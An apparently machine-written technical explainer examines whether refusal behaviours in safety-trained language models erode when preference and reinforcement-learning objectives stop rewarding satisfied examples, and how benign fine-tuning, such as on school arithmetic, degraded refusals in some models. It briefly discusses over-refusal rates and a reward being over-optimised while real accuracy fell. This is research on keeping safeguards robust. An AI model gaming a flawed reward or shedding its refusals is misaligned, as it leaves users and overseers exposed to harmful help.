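# Whether well-learned safety behaviours become fragile when training stops rewarding satisfied examples

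## What it means for a safety behaviour to be learned, satisfied and lost

Safety training teaches a large language model to decline requests for harmful help. Many training methods change the model most in response to examples it gets wrong, and little or not at all in response to those it already gets right. Models often learn early to refuse openly harmful requests, so these refusals may go unreinforced for much of training, and then during further training unrelated to safety. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the refusals fragile, partly because a refusal can disappear for several reasons.

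### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy. A base model may also continue a request for instructions on robbing a bank with some instructions, because it has not been taught to decline.

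The adjusting works the same way at every stage. A loss function scores how bad the model's output is on an example. The gradient of that loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, and each number tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The training program then moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

In practice, the program averages the gradients of a small batch of examples before each step. An example whose gradient is zero adds nothing to the step, but the other examples in the batch still change the weights, and the model uses those same weights to answer the zero-gradient example.

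Post-training is the training that comes after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model requests with good answers and raises the probability of those answers, token by token. For safety, developers include harmful requests answered with refusals, which are replies that decline to help. After this training, the model answers the bank-robbery request with "I can't help with that" most of the time.

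A model can reply safely without refusing. OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. With GPT-5, it introduced a method that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. Refusals are easier to count than other safe replies, and fine-tuning experiments mostly track refusals.

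Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. If the request is for help planning a bank robbery, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer is a plan. The pair's margin is how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than the rejected one. The simplest of several ways to measure it is to take the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

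Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on the pairs without a separate scoring model, measures the margin against a frozen reference, usually the model as it stood before preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives the reward that DPO implies for an answer y to a prompt x: β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability under the current model, π_ref the probability under the frozen reference, and β a constant. Subtracting the reward of the rejected answer y⁻ from that of the preferred answer y⁺ removes the prompt term:

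margin = β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

Suppose training has made the refusal four times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the robbery plan a tenth as probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × log 40, or about 0.37. The margin measures change from the reference, so it is positive even if the reference favoured the plan by more than forty to one, in which case the trained model still favours the plan.

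In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. It writes several for each request, and the training program scores them and raises the probability of those that scored well. A program may assign the score by checking the answer, as in arithmetic, or a second model may assign it by predicting human ratings. Suppose the model refuses harmful requests 99 times in 100 by the end of this stage.

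Later fine-tuning is any training that a developer or customer does after safety training, usually on data with no safety examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) call data "benign" if they contain no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. School arithmetic is a clear example.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this last step on real models. OLMo-2-13B, an open model whose developers had used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, complied with three of 288 harmful test requests (1.0%). The researchers then fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in three runs with different random seeds. The resulting models complied with between 24% and 36% of the same requests. Llama-3.1-8B,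 a smaller model from Meta, went from 0.7% to 0.3% after the same training, so models that refuse about 99% of harmful requests can differ greatly in how well their refusals survive fine-tuning.

### Where the training signal stops

Once the model learns to refuse the bank robber, midway through safety training, the robber's request becomes a satisfied example, meaning one on which the model already does what the objective calls for. Some methods decide this by a threshold, such as a margin above a set value. Others require success on every sampled attempt, which a model can achieve even if it still fails occasionally. A model that refuses a request with probability 0.99 will refuse in all of eight independent attempts about 92% of the time (0.99 to the eighth power), and training then has no failure to correct.

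A saturating objective is one whose gradient falls to zero, or nearly zero, on satisfied examples. If training on other material weakens the model's refusal of the bank-robbery request, that example stops being satisfied and its gradient returns. This returning gradient, called the restoring signal, exists only while training still samples the example. During arithmetic training that contains no harmful requests, the refusal can keep weakening with no restoring signal to correct it.

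Designers mostly want saturation. In reinforcement learning, every signal requires a complete attempt from the model, and Verma reports that at scale, generating these attempts takes more computing time than calculating the gradients. When every attempt at a request gets the same score, there is nothing to reinforce, so the computing time is better used on requests the model still fails. Stopping early also limits the harm from a flawed reward, which a model can keep increasing after its real performance has begun to fall. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on the real task dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Continuing to train refusals the model has already mastered means accepting some of these drawbacks.

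### What counts as a loss

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning caused by training on new data. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to refusals. It treats safety training as the first task and training on a customer's data as the second, which overwrites part of what the model learned in the first. The standard remedy is rehearsal, also called replay, which mixes examples of the earlier behaviour into the later training. For refusals, this means including harmful requests again, which brings back the training signal that restores refusals if they weaken.

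A model could stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them as well as before but helps anyway, so "forgetting" may be too strong a word. Cao and colleagues tested for this difference in 138 fine-tuned models. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138, including models that complied with most of the harmful ones. A probe can't show that a model uses the information it detects, but this result makes it hard to argue that these models had lost the distinction. In what follows, "lost" means that the behaviour is lost.

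Two rates measure the behaviour. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. Papers usually call it the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a standard example, "How to kill a python process", which an over-refusing model may refuse because it contains the word "kill", although the question is about stopping a computer program.

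A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero, a perfect score, and is useless. Nor can one rate stand in for the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both on 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Four of their models, tested on a benchmark called OR-Bench, show how far the two can part:

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
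|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refuses two harmless prompts in five and still helps with more than one harmful prompt in ten.

Measuring both harmful compliance and over-refusal after later fine-tuning is more informative than measuring either alone. If harmful compliance rises while over-refusal falls, the model has become more willing to answer requests in general, but if over-refusal stays the same, the damage is more specific to harmful requests. Repairs also need to be checked on both measures. Alssum and colleagues found that two methods that replayed safety data kept harmful compliance low but left the model refusing far more harmless prompts than ordinary fine-tuning did.

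Both rates also depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two such judges agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. A change measured by one judge within one study is therefore more reliable evidence than a comparison of rates across studies.

### Three claims that can be true separately

The worry about fragile refusals contains three claims. Each could hold while the other two fail, and each needs its own experiment.

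Within-run drift is the claim that a model gets worse on satisfied examples during a single training run, after the objective stops rewarding improvement on them. To test this, researchers would record each example's margin, or its rate of correct answers, when it becomes satisfied and again at later checkpoints. A steady decline would support the claim, especially if a matched run with an objective that never saturates showed no such decline. Level or rising margins would count against it. Margins can keep rising because training on one refusal often strengthens similar ones. Examples that slip and promptly recover would show that drift occurs but the restoring signal works, so the key measure is how many examples have not recovered when the run ends.

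Even if the behaviour has not weakened by then, a saturating objective might have stopped strengthening it too soon, leaving refusals that look reliable but have little margin. This is the claim of thin reserve, and some arithmetic shows why it is plausible. A model that refuses with probability 0.99 and one that refuses with probability 0.9999 are hard to tell apart on a test of a few hundred prompts. In log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing), the first is at about 4.6 and the second at about 9.2. If later fine-tuning lowers both by 5, the first model refuses 40% of the time and the second 98.5%.

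The argument is weakest in assuming that both models lose the same 5. Training that produces a larger margin might also make the behaviour easier for later training to shift. A clean test would train two copies of one model on the same safety data until both refuse equally often, using a saturating objective for one and an objective that keeps rewarding larger margins for the other. Both copies would then get the same arithmetic training. If the thin-reserve explanation is right, the copy trained with the saturating objective should lose more refusals. Equal losses would count against the explanation even if that copy had started with smaller margins, because the other copy's larger margins would not have protected its refusals. Comparing OLMo with Llama cannot replace this experiment because the two differ in size, data and nearly every step of their training.

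The remaining claim, erosion by omission, is that refusals weaken because later training leaves out safety examples, so nothing corrects a slip. This does not depend on saturation, and could be true even of a model whose original objective kept training it on examples it already satisfied. A fall in refusals after later fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that the original objective was at fault. Llama's result rules out the simplest version of the claim, that leaving out safety examples is enough to cause damage, since training on 1,600 arithmetic examples did not weaken its refusals.

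Two later training runs that differ only in whether they include some safety examples could test erosion by omission. The claim would be supported if refusals survived with the safety examples and faded without them. If refusals faded equally in both runs, that would cast doubt on it. Even a clear difference between the runs would leave some doubt about the cause. The new data may actively teach compliance, as a set of cheerful answers to every request might well do, and the safety examples may be countering that lesson rather than filling a gap. Varying the new data while leaving safety examples out of every run would help separate the two explanations. If only some kinds of data weaken refusals, the absence of safety examples cannot be the whole explanation.

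## How preference losses treat pairs the model already ranks correctly

A preference loss is a function of a pair's margin, and its slope at that margin determines how strongly the pair moves the weights. The slope is usually steep when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Once the model ranks it correctly, the slope depends on the loss. It may fade without ever reaching zero, drop to exactly zero at a threshold, or change sign, in which case further training shrinks the margin.

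### The weight DPO puts on a pair

In DPO, the margin m stands for a prediction about human raters. If m is the margin between a refusal and a robbery plan, a rater should prefer the refusal with probability σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m). A margin of 0 corresponds to an even chance, 2 to 88% and 5 to 99.3%. The loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(m)

The gradient takes two steps. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The margin in turn depends on the weights only through the current model's two log-probabilities, because the reference model never changes:

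∇m = β [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

Multiplying the two gives

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracket is the direction that favours the refusal over the plan, and σ(−m) is the pair's weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method and derived this gradient in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They found that the language model could degenerate when trained without the weight, so the fading is deliberate.

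| Margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Shift in the refusal-to-plan probability ratio since the reference, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 2 | 0.12 | e^20, about 5 × 10^8 |
| 5 | 0.007 | e^50, about 5 × 10^21 |

Ordinary DPO almost stops training on satisfied pairs, even though its formula has no threshold. About 75 pairs at a margin of 5 have the same total weight as one pair at a margin of 0.

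The extreme ratios in the last column are plausible because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If each token of a 200-token robbery plan becomes 10% less probable, the whole plan becomes e^21 times less probable, which adds 2.1 to the margin at β = 0.1. A short refusal paired with a short bad answer has fewer tokens to build up a margin, so the pair may keep a substantial weight for longer.

A weight of 0.007 matters mostly because it is small relative to the weights of other pairs in training. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the direction of the updates unchanged, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RePO*. If every pair in the data reached a margin of 5 together, the steps would shrink by much less than the table suggests. In a mixed batch, the unsatisfied pairs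 largely determine the direction of the update.

### Hinges, targets and a bell curve

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that several preference losses apply different standard classification losses to the same margin, m. DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), which equals −log σ(m). SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and IPO uses the squared loss, (m − 1)².

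The hinge has a constant slope below its threshold and none above it. In the original method, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, tested on summaries of Reddit posts, the hinge acts on raw log-probabilities with no reference model:

L = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

SLiC's margin δ is set to 1, so the hinge term gives no gradient once the preferred answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. That would be a very small margin for a refusal. The last term of the loss is ordinary supervised training on a target answer y_ref, weighted by λ. It still supplies a gradient when the hinge does not, so SLiC as a whole does not stop training on satisfied pairs.

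Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, built APO-hinge-zero, which puts a separate hinge on each answer:

L = max(0, 1 − β r(y⁺)) + max(0, 1 + β r(y⁻))

Here r is the reward that DPO implies for an answer. The preferred answer's gradient vanishes when r(y⁺) reaches 1/β, and the rejected answer's gradient vanishes when r(y⁻) falls to −1/β. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and had trouble setting the threshold. At β = 0.1 most examples never reached it, and at β of 1 or more the gradients vanished after a few iterations and learning stalled. As printed, the formula multiplies by β twice, once inside r, so at β = 0.1 an answer's log-probability would have to change by 100.

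Yao and colleagues' model won 36.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. The version without hinges won 34.0%, and the standard deviation was about 1.7 points. They credit the hinge with concentrating training on hard examples, but they also report that it rarely switched off at the setting they used, so the gain, if it is real, probably has another cause.

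IPO's squared loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin and pulls back any pair that overshoots. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that this quadratic form discourages probability ratios from straying far from the reference. IPO was designed to address a weakness in DPO. If raters always prefer the refusal, DPO's logistic loss reaches its minimum only at an infinite margin, and DPO then overrides the constraint that should keep the model near its reference, as *SLIME* (2026) explains. Disagreement among raters removes the problem. If one rater in ten prefers the robbery plan, for example, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2. But raters are most likely to be unanimous on safety data, since few will vote for the robbery plan.

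IPO's target is the same for every pair, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, whether the choice is between a refusal and a robbery plan or between two almost equally good summaries. Like DPO's margin, that target is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it as a constant, 1/(2τ), added to the reference model's log-ratio. With τ at 0.1, the constant is 5, which multiplies the reference model's odds of the refusal over the plan by about 148. The plan may still be more likely than the refusal if the reference model strongly favoured it.

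Label smoothing, an option Yao and colleagues describe in the TRL training library, gives DPO a similar turning point. It treats each label as wrong with probability ε, which changes the weight to σ(−m) − ε, where m is the margin. At ε = 0.1, the weight is zero at a margin of 2.2 and negative at larger margins. The default is ε = 0, which turns smoothing off.

SimPO drops the reference model and defines its margin as β times the difference between the answers' average log-probabilities per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also subtract a target γ inside the sigmoid:

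L = −log σ(m − γ)

The weight is then σ(γ − m). It is still 0.5 when the margin reaches the target, and then fades as DPO's does, so *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) understates the push when it describes it as persisting until the target is reached. On well-satisfied pairs, the target multiplies the weight by about e^γ, or 2.7 when γ is 1. Meng and colleagues recommend setting γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and found that answers got worse when it was too large.

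*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes how the loss weights pairs the model ranks wrongly. It builds on an earlier finding that DPO seldom corrects these pairs, despite weighting them most. With p = σ(m) and a small exponent k, the loss is −p^k log p, and each pair's weight is p^k (1 − p)(1 + k log p). This weight is low for satisfied pairs and for badly wrong ones, and peaks between them.

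The table below shows each loss's push on the margin, which is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. Positive numbers widen the margin and negative numbers narrow it. SimPO's margin is on its own scale, and APO-hinge-zero behaves as in the hinge row, but for each answer separately.

| Loss | Formula | m = −5 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
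| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 12 | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | −log σ(m − 1) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| FocalPO, k = 0.05 | −p^k log p | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

FocalPO gives satisfied pairs practically the same weight as DPO does, although its paper presents it as a method that concentrates on correctly ranked pairs. Satisfied pairs get a larger share of the total weight only because FocalPO gives less weight to badly wrong pairs. At k = 0.05, its bell-shaped weighting curve peaks at a margin of about −2.2, so the most heavily weighted pairs are ones the model still ranks wrongly. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B scored 54.7% after FocalPO, 53.7% after SimPO and 48.2% after DPO. Liu and colleagues also tried a weighting that favours wrong pairs. It did worse than DPO, but they used an exponent of 1 for it and 0.05 for the best-performing version.

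It is unclear how much the choice of loss affects answer quality. Tang and colleagues compared six losses on a summarisation task and found similar peak performance once they had tuned β for each. The best β was around 1 for the squared loss and around 10 for the logistic loss. These comparisons measure answer quality straight after training, so they provide little evidence about how long a refusal would survive later fine-tuning.

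### What more training adds

DPO's weight never reaches zero, so in principle a developer could build up a reserve by continuing to train on satisfied pairs. A model with one variable shows the price. Suppose a single pair's margin rises in proportion to its weight:

dm/dt = c σ(−m) = c / (1 + e^m)

The constant c covers the step size and the size of the gradients. Rearranging and integrating from a margin of zero gives

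m + e^m − 1 = ct

For margins above about 3, the exponential term dominates, so m ≈ ln(ct). With c = 1, the margin reaches 2 after 8.4 units of training, 5 after 152, and 7.3 after about 1,490. At these larger margins, ten times as much training increases the margin by only about ln 10, or 2.3.

If the margin were simply the log-odds of refusing, raising the refusal rate from 99% to 99.99% would move the margin from 4.6 to 9.2 and take nearly a hundred times as much training as reaching 99%. DPO scales its margin by β, so at β = 0.1, raising the margin by 2.3 means shifting the log-ratio of the two answers by 23. Each increase of 2.3 in the margin still multiplies the training needed by ten.

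Adding SimPO's target margin γ to the same equation gives m ≈ γ + ln(ct), so raising γ from 0 to 1 adds as much margin as training 2.7 times as long. In this model, the margin under a hinge loss rises steadily to the threshold of 1 and stops there, while under IPO it approaches 1 ever more slowly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that logarithmic growth holds well beyond one variable. Their setting is a linear classifier on data that some straight boundary separates perfectly, trained by gradient descent with a fixed step size and a loss whose tail is exponential, such as the logistic. The weights after t steps are

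w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and for almost all datasets ρ(t) stays bounded. Every example's margin goes to infinity, at a logarithmic pace, while the loss falls as 1/t. Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the gradient, because everyone else's weight has shrunk exponentially faster. That part should carry over to preference pairs: long training mostly improves the least secure ones.

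Several of the theorem's assumptions don't hold for a language model. It is far from linear, and Soudry and colleagues say that Adam changes which solution training favours. Growing weights can also raise a margin without moving the boundary. In a linear model, that growth still protects against a later weight change of a fixed size, but in a deep network, larger weights may also make the output more sensitive to such a change.

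Margins grow slowly because of the loss, and a different schedule avoids this. Lizama (2020), in *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss*, started with a hinge loss, which provides no gradient once every example passes the threshold, and raised the threshold each time that happened. For linear classifiers, the distance from the best attainable margin then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, compared with 1/log t for logistic loss. Someone who wanted larger margins on refusals could raise the threshold instead of training a hundred times as long, if doing so didn't degrade the model's other answers too much.

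### A pair with no gradient is still in the data

Wu and colleagues describe their hinge loss, RePO, as filtering out pairs whose margin exceeds a cutoff. This filtering applies only to the current update, because the loss checks a pair's margin each time the pair comes up in training. If the margin has slipped below the cutoff, the loss pushes it back up as strongly as it would for a pair the model has never ranked correctly. Deleting the pair from the dataset would remove that protection.

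The losses restore a slipping margin in different ways. Suppose other examples in the same run drag it down at a steady rate. The margin settles where the push from the loss balances the drag:

| Drag, as a share of c | DPO settles at | Hinge settles at | IPO settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 90% | −2.2 | 1 | 0.55 |

DPO keeps a much larger margin than a hinge loss under a weak drag. Under a strong drag, DPO lets the pair fall into the wrong order, while the hinge still holds the margin at its threshold. The hinge does nothing to stop drift above that threshold. Whether this counts as fragile depends on where the threshold is. If the model refuses reliably at that margin, the drift is harmless while training continues.

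Once later fine-tuning leaves out a pair, its margin falls at the rate of the drag, whichever loss built it. If the drag is equal for both, a margin that starts at 4.6 takes 4.6 times as long to reach zero as one that starts at 1. Measuring margins over successive rounds of DPO can help to check that assumption.

The restoring signal may also be weaker within a run than a pair's presence in the data suggests. Liu and colleagues trained for one epoch, a single pass through the dataset, so each pair came up only once. If the model later slips on a pair, any repair must come from similar pairs later in the pass. A dataset with thousands of varied harmful requests can provide that, but one with a handful of requests about a rare hazard may not. Yao and colleagues made three passes, which gives each pair two chances to recover after its first appearance.

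In RePO's training logs, 48% of pairs had zero gradient at step 200 and 58% at step 400, out of 467 steps. These pairs were above the cutoff, which was set at 0.4 on SimPO's per-token margin (without the β). Because they contributed nothing to training, the growth in their share means that updates from the remaining pairs moved more pairs above the cutoff than below it. A falling share would have suggested widespread drift. Individual pairs may still have dropped below the cutoff, since the share doesn't fall if others replace them.

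As the cutoff rose, the average margin kept widening, but scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-optimising the training measure. Lowering the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.2 during the run worked better than keeping it fixed. Developers who tune for answer quality will therefore tend to choose settings that leave many pairs without a gradient.

### Why a wide margin need not mean a likely refusal

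A margin depends only on how probable the two answers in a pair are relative to each other, so it can widen while the preferred answer becomes less probable. Suppose that before training, a model gives a particular refusal 20% of the time, a particular robbery plan 10% of the time, and other answers the remaining 70%. After training, it gives the refusal 10% of the time and the plan 0.1%. The margin has widened because the refusal was twice as probable as the plan and is now a hundred times as probable, yet the model gives that refusal half as often. Nearly 90% of its answers are now outside the pair, and these could be differently worded refusals or other robbery plans.

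Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the cause gradient entanglement. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g⁻ that of the rejected answer's. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

Δ log π(y⁺|x) ≈ C (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

Δ log π(y⁻|x) ≈ C (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where C is the step size times βσ(−m). The product g⁺·g⁻ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. When it is smaller than both squared lengths, the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less. When it lies between them, both move in the same direction. With ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by C and the rejected answer's by 4C. The log-ratio between them still grows by 3C, as the loss requires. If the preferred answer has the longer gradient,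 both probabilities can rise, and in safety training that means a harmful answer becoming more likely while the loss improves.

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on summaries and found that under DPO the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers tended to fall together. The same happened to the per-token averages under SimPO and IPO. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports a related pattern, in which DPO's rewards for both answers were high in the first steps and low for the rest of training. Meng and colleagues checked the ranking directly and found that, after DPO, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

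Shared wording makes entanglement worse. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs of answers that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The probability of the correct answer rose when the answer was that single word. It fell when both answers continued with the same words, and fell further when the shared ending was longer. By this reasoning, a refusal and a robbery plan, which have few words in common, should be less entangled than "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that". This extrapolates from sentiment labels and still needs to be measured on refusals.

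The factor C contains the weight σ(−m), so both probabilities stop moving as the pair becomes satisfied. If the refusal has lost probability by then, DPO provides almost no gradient to restore it. A term that acts on the preferred answer alone can correct this. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the preferred answer's log-probability rose consistently under SLiC-HF and three other methods that include such a term. APO-hinge-zero's separate hinges serve the same purpose. The hinge on the refusal keeps its full slope until the refusal is probable enough, however improbable the plan already is.

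## Why reinforcement learning gives no signal on prompts that always succeed

Every preference pair includes a bad answer, such as a robbery plan, so DPO can keep making that answer less likely long after the model has stopped writing such plans. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the bad answer itself. If it refuses a harmful request on every attempt, the standard method has nothing to compare the refusals with, so the request adds nothing to the update.

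### One GRPO update, step by step

That method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an answer to each prompt should score. GRPO avoids this extra computation by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

Take the bank-robbery request and a group size G of 8. The model writes eight answers, and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 if it refuses and 0 if it helps. The training program then works out each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation:

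A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose seven answers refuse and one contains a plan. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each refusal has an advantage of +0.38 and the plan has −2.65. The program moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) Σ A_i ∇log π(y_i|x)

This makes every token of the refusals slightly more probable and every token of the plan much less probable. Full GRPO also limits how much one set of samples can change a token's probability and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

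If all eight answers refuse, the mean reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero if all eight help. In both cases, the reward contributes no gradient for that prompt.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with yes-or-no rewards, the update for a prompt is exactly

σ (s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here k is the number of correct answers, s₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers, and s₋ is the same average over the wrong ones. The multiplier σ, which is also the standard deviation of the rewards, is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct, 0.33 when seven are correct and 0 when all eight are correct. One wrong answer in eight therefore gives two-thirds of the largest possible multiplier. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so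 its multiplier is σ², which is 0.11 for one wrong answer and 0.25 for an even split.

The training signal disappears only when every response in a group gets the same reward, which will rarely happen with a reward model that gives graded scores. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are refusals, and four score 0.90 while the other four score 0.91. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.005 gives advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if four responses had been refusals and four had been robbery plans. But the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so this update favours some refusals over others and does little to favour refusing over helping.

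### How often a group is silent

If the model succeeds with probability p and its answers are independent, the chance that all G of them get the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The table applies this to refusals. Its last column shows the average push on the log-odds of refusing, in a simplified model where training can change only those log-odds. Groups that give no signal count as zero in the average.

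| Refusal rate | Silent groups, G = 8 | Silent groups, G = 16 | Average push, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.003 |
| 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 0.026 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 0.026 |

At a 99% refusal rate, about one group of sampled responses in 13 gives GRPO any signal. If the rate slips to 90%, more than half of groups do, and the average push is eight times as strong. This pushes the refusal rate back up, provided training still samples the prompt.

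When failures are rare, nearly every mixed group contains exactly one, and GRPO's push, averaged over many visits to a prompt, is about √(G − 1) × (1 − p). This average shrinks in proportion to the failure rate, much as DPO's weight shrinks in proportion to the predicted chance of a wrong ranking. But DPO gives a satisfied pair a small push every time, while GRPO gives a satisfied prompt a large push only rarely. A run that visits each prompt five times has about a two-in-three chance of never correcting a particular refusal that holds 99% of the time.

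As with preference pairs, similar prompts can make up for this. If the data contain a thousand harmful requests of a common kind, each with a 99% success rate, about 77 will give a signal on each pass.

The bottom half of the table shows that GRPO gets as little signal when the refusal rate has fallen to 1% as when it holds at 99%, because nearly every group then consists entirely of harmful answers. DPO doesn't have this weakness, since its updates are largest on the pairs it ranks most wrongly. The refusal rate is unlikely to fall that far between two visits to a prompt in one run, but a developer who tries to restore refusals with GRPO after damaging fine-tuning could face this problem.

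Silent groups are common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a run on competition mathematics with G = 8 and found zero reward variance in 59% of its 16,882 steps. The share rose from 54% early on to 62% late in the run. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

The average success rate understates how often training gets no signal. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics. When they measured success on each problem, the model never solved 57.5% of them and always solved 22.5%. If every problem were equally hard, the average success rate of 32.5% would imply that 56% of groups of two answers give no signal, but the true figure was 90%. Safety data probably have a similar split, with many requests that the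 model always refuses and a few that it nearly always gets wrong.

In Nie and colleagues' main training log, 55% of groups gave no signal because every response was wrong, and 14.5% because every response was correct. For prompts that a model refuses from the start, all-correct groups would outnumber all-wrong ones.

*ERPO* (2026) notes that the reference penalty can still act on a silent group. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. If the reference model also refuses the robbery request, the penalty resists drift away from refusal. If the model learned the refusal during this reinforcement learning, the penalty pulls it back towards helping, and a silent group has no reward gradient to oppose that pull. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.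 Without it, a silent group has neither a reward gradient nor a penalty gradient.

When training makes several passes over the same set of answers, the snapshot of the model that generated them can act as a more temporary anchor. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), if updates from other prompts change the model's answers on a prompt that gives no signal, the method pulls those answers back towards the snapshot. GRPO does the same when it includes a penalty for moving away from the snapshot. Each new batch starts from a new snapshot, so this pull doesn't correct slow drift over many batches.

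### Whether training still samples the prompt

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *MCPO* (2026) both studied how a model's answers drift on prompts that give no training signal, as training on other prompts changes the weights. If the model starts to make mistakes on a prompt it had mastered, meaning one on which every sampled answer was correct at some point, how soon they are corrected depends on how the training program handles mastered prompts.

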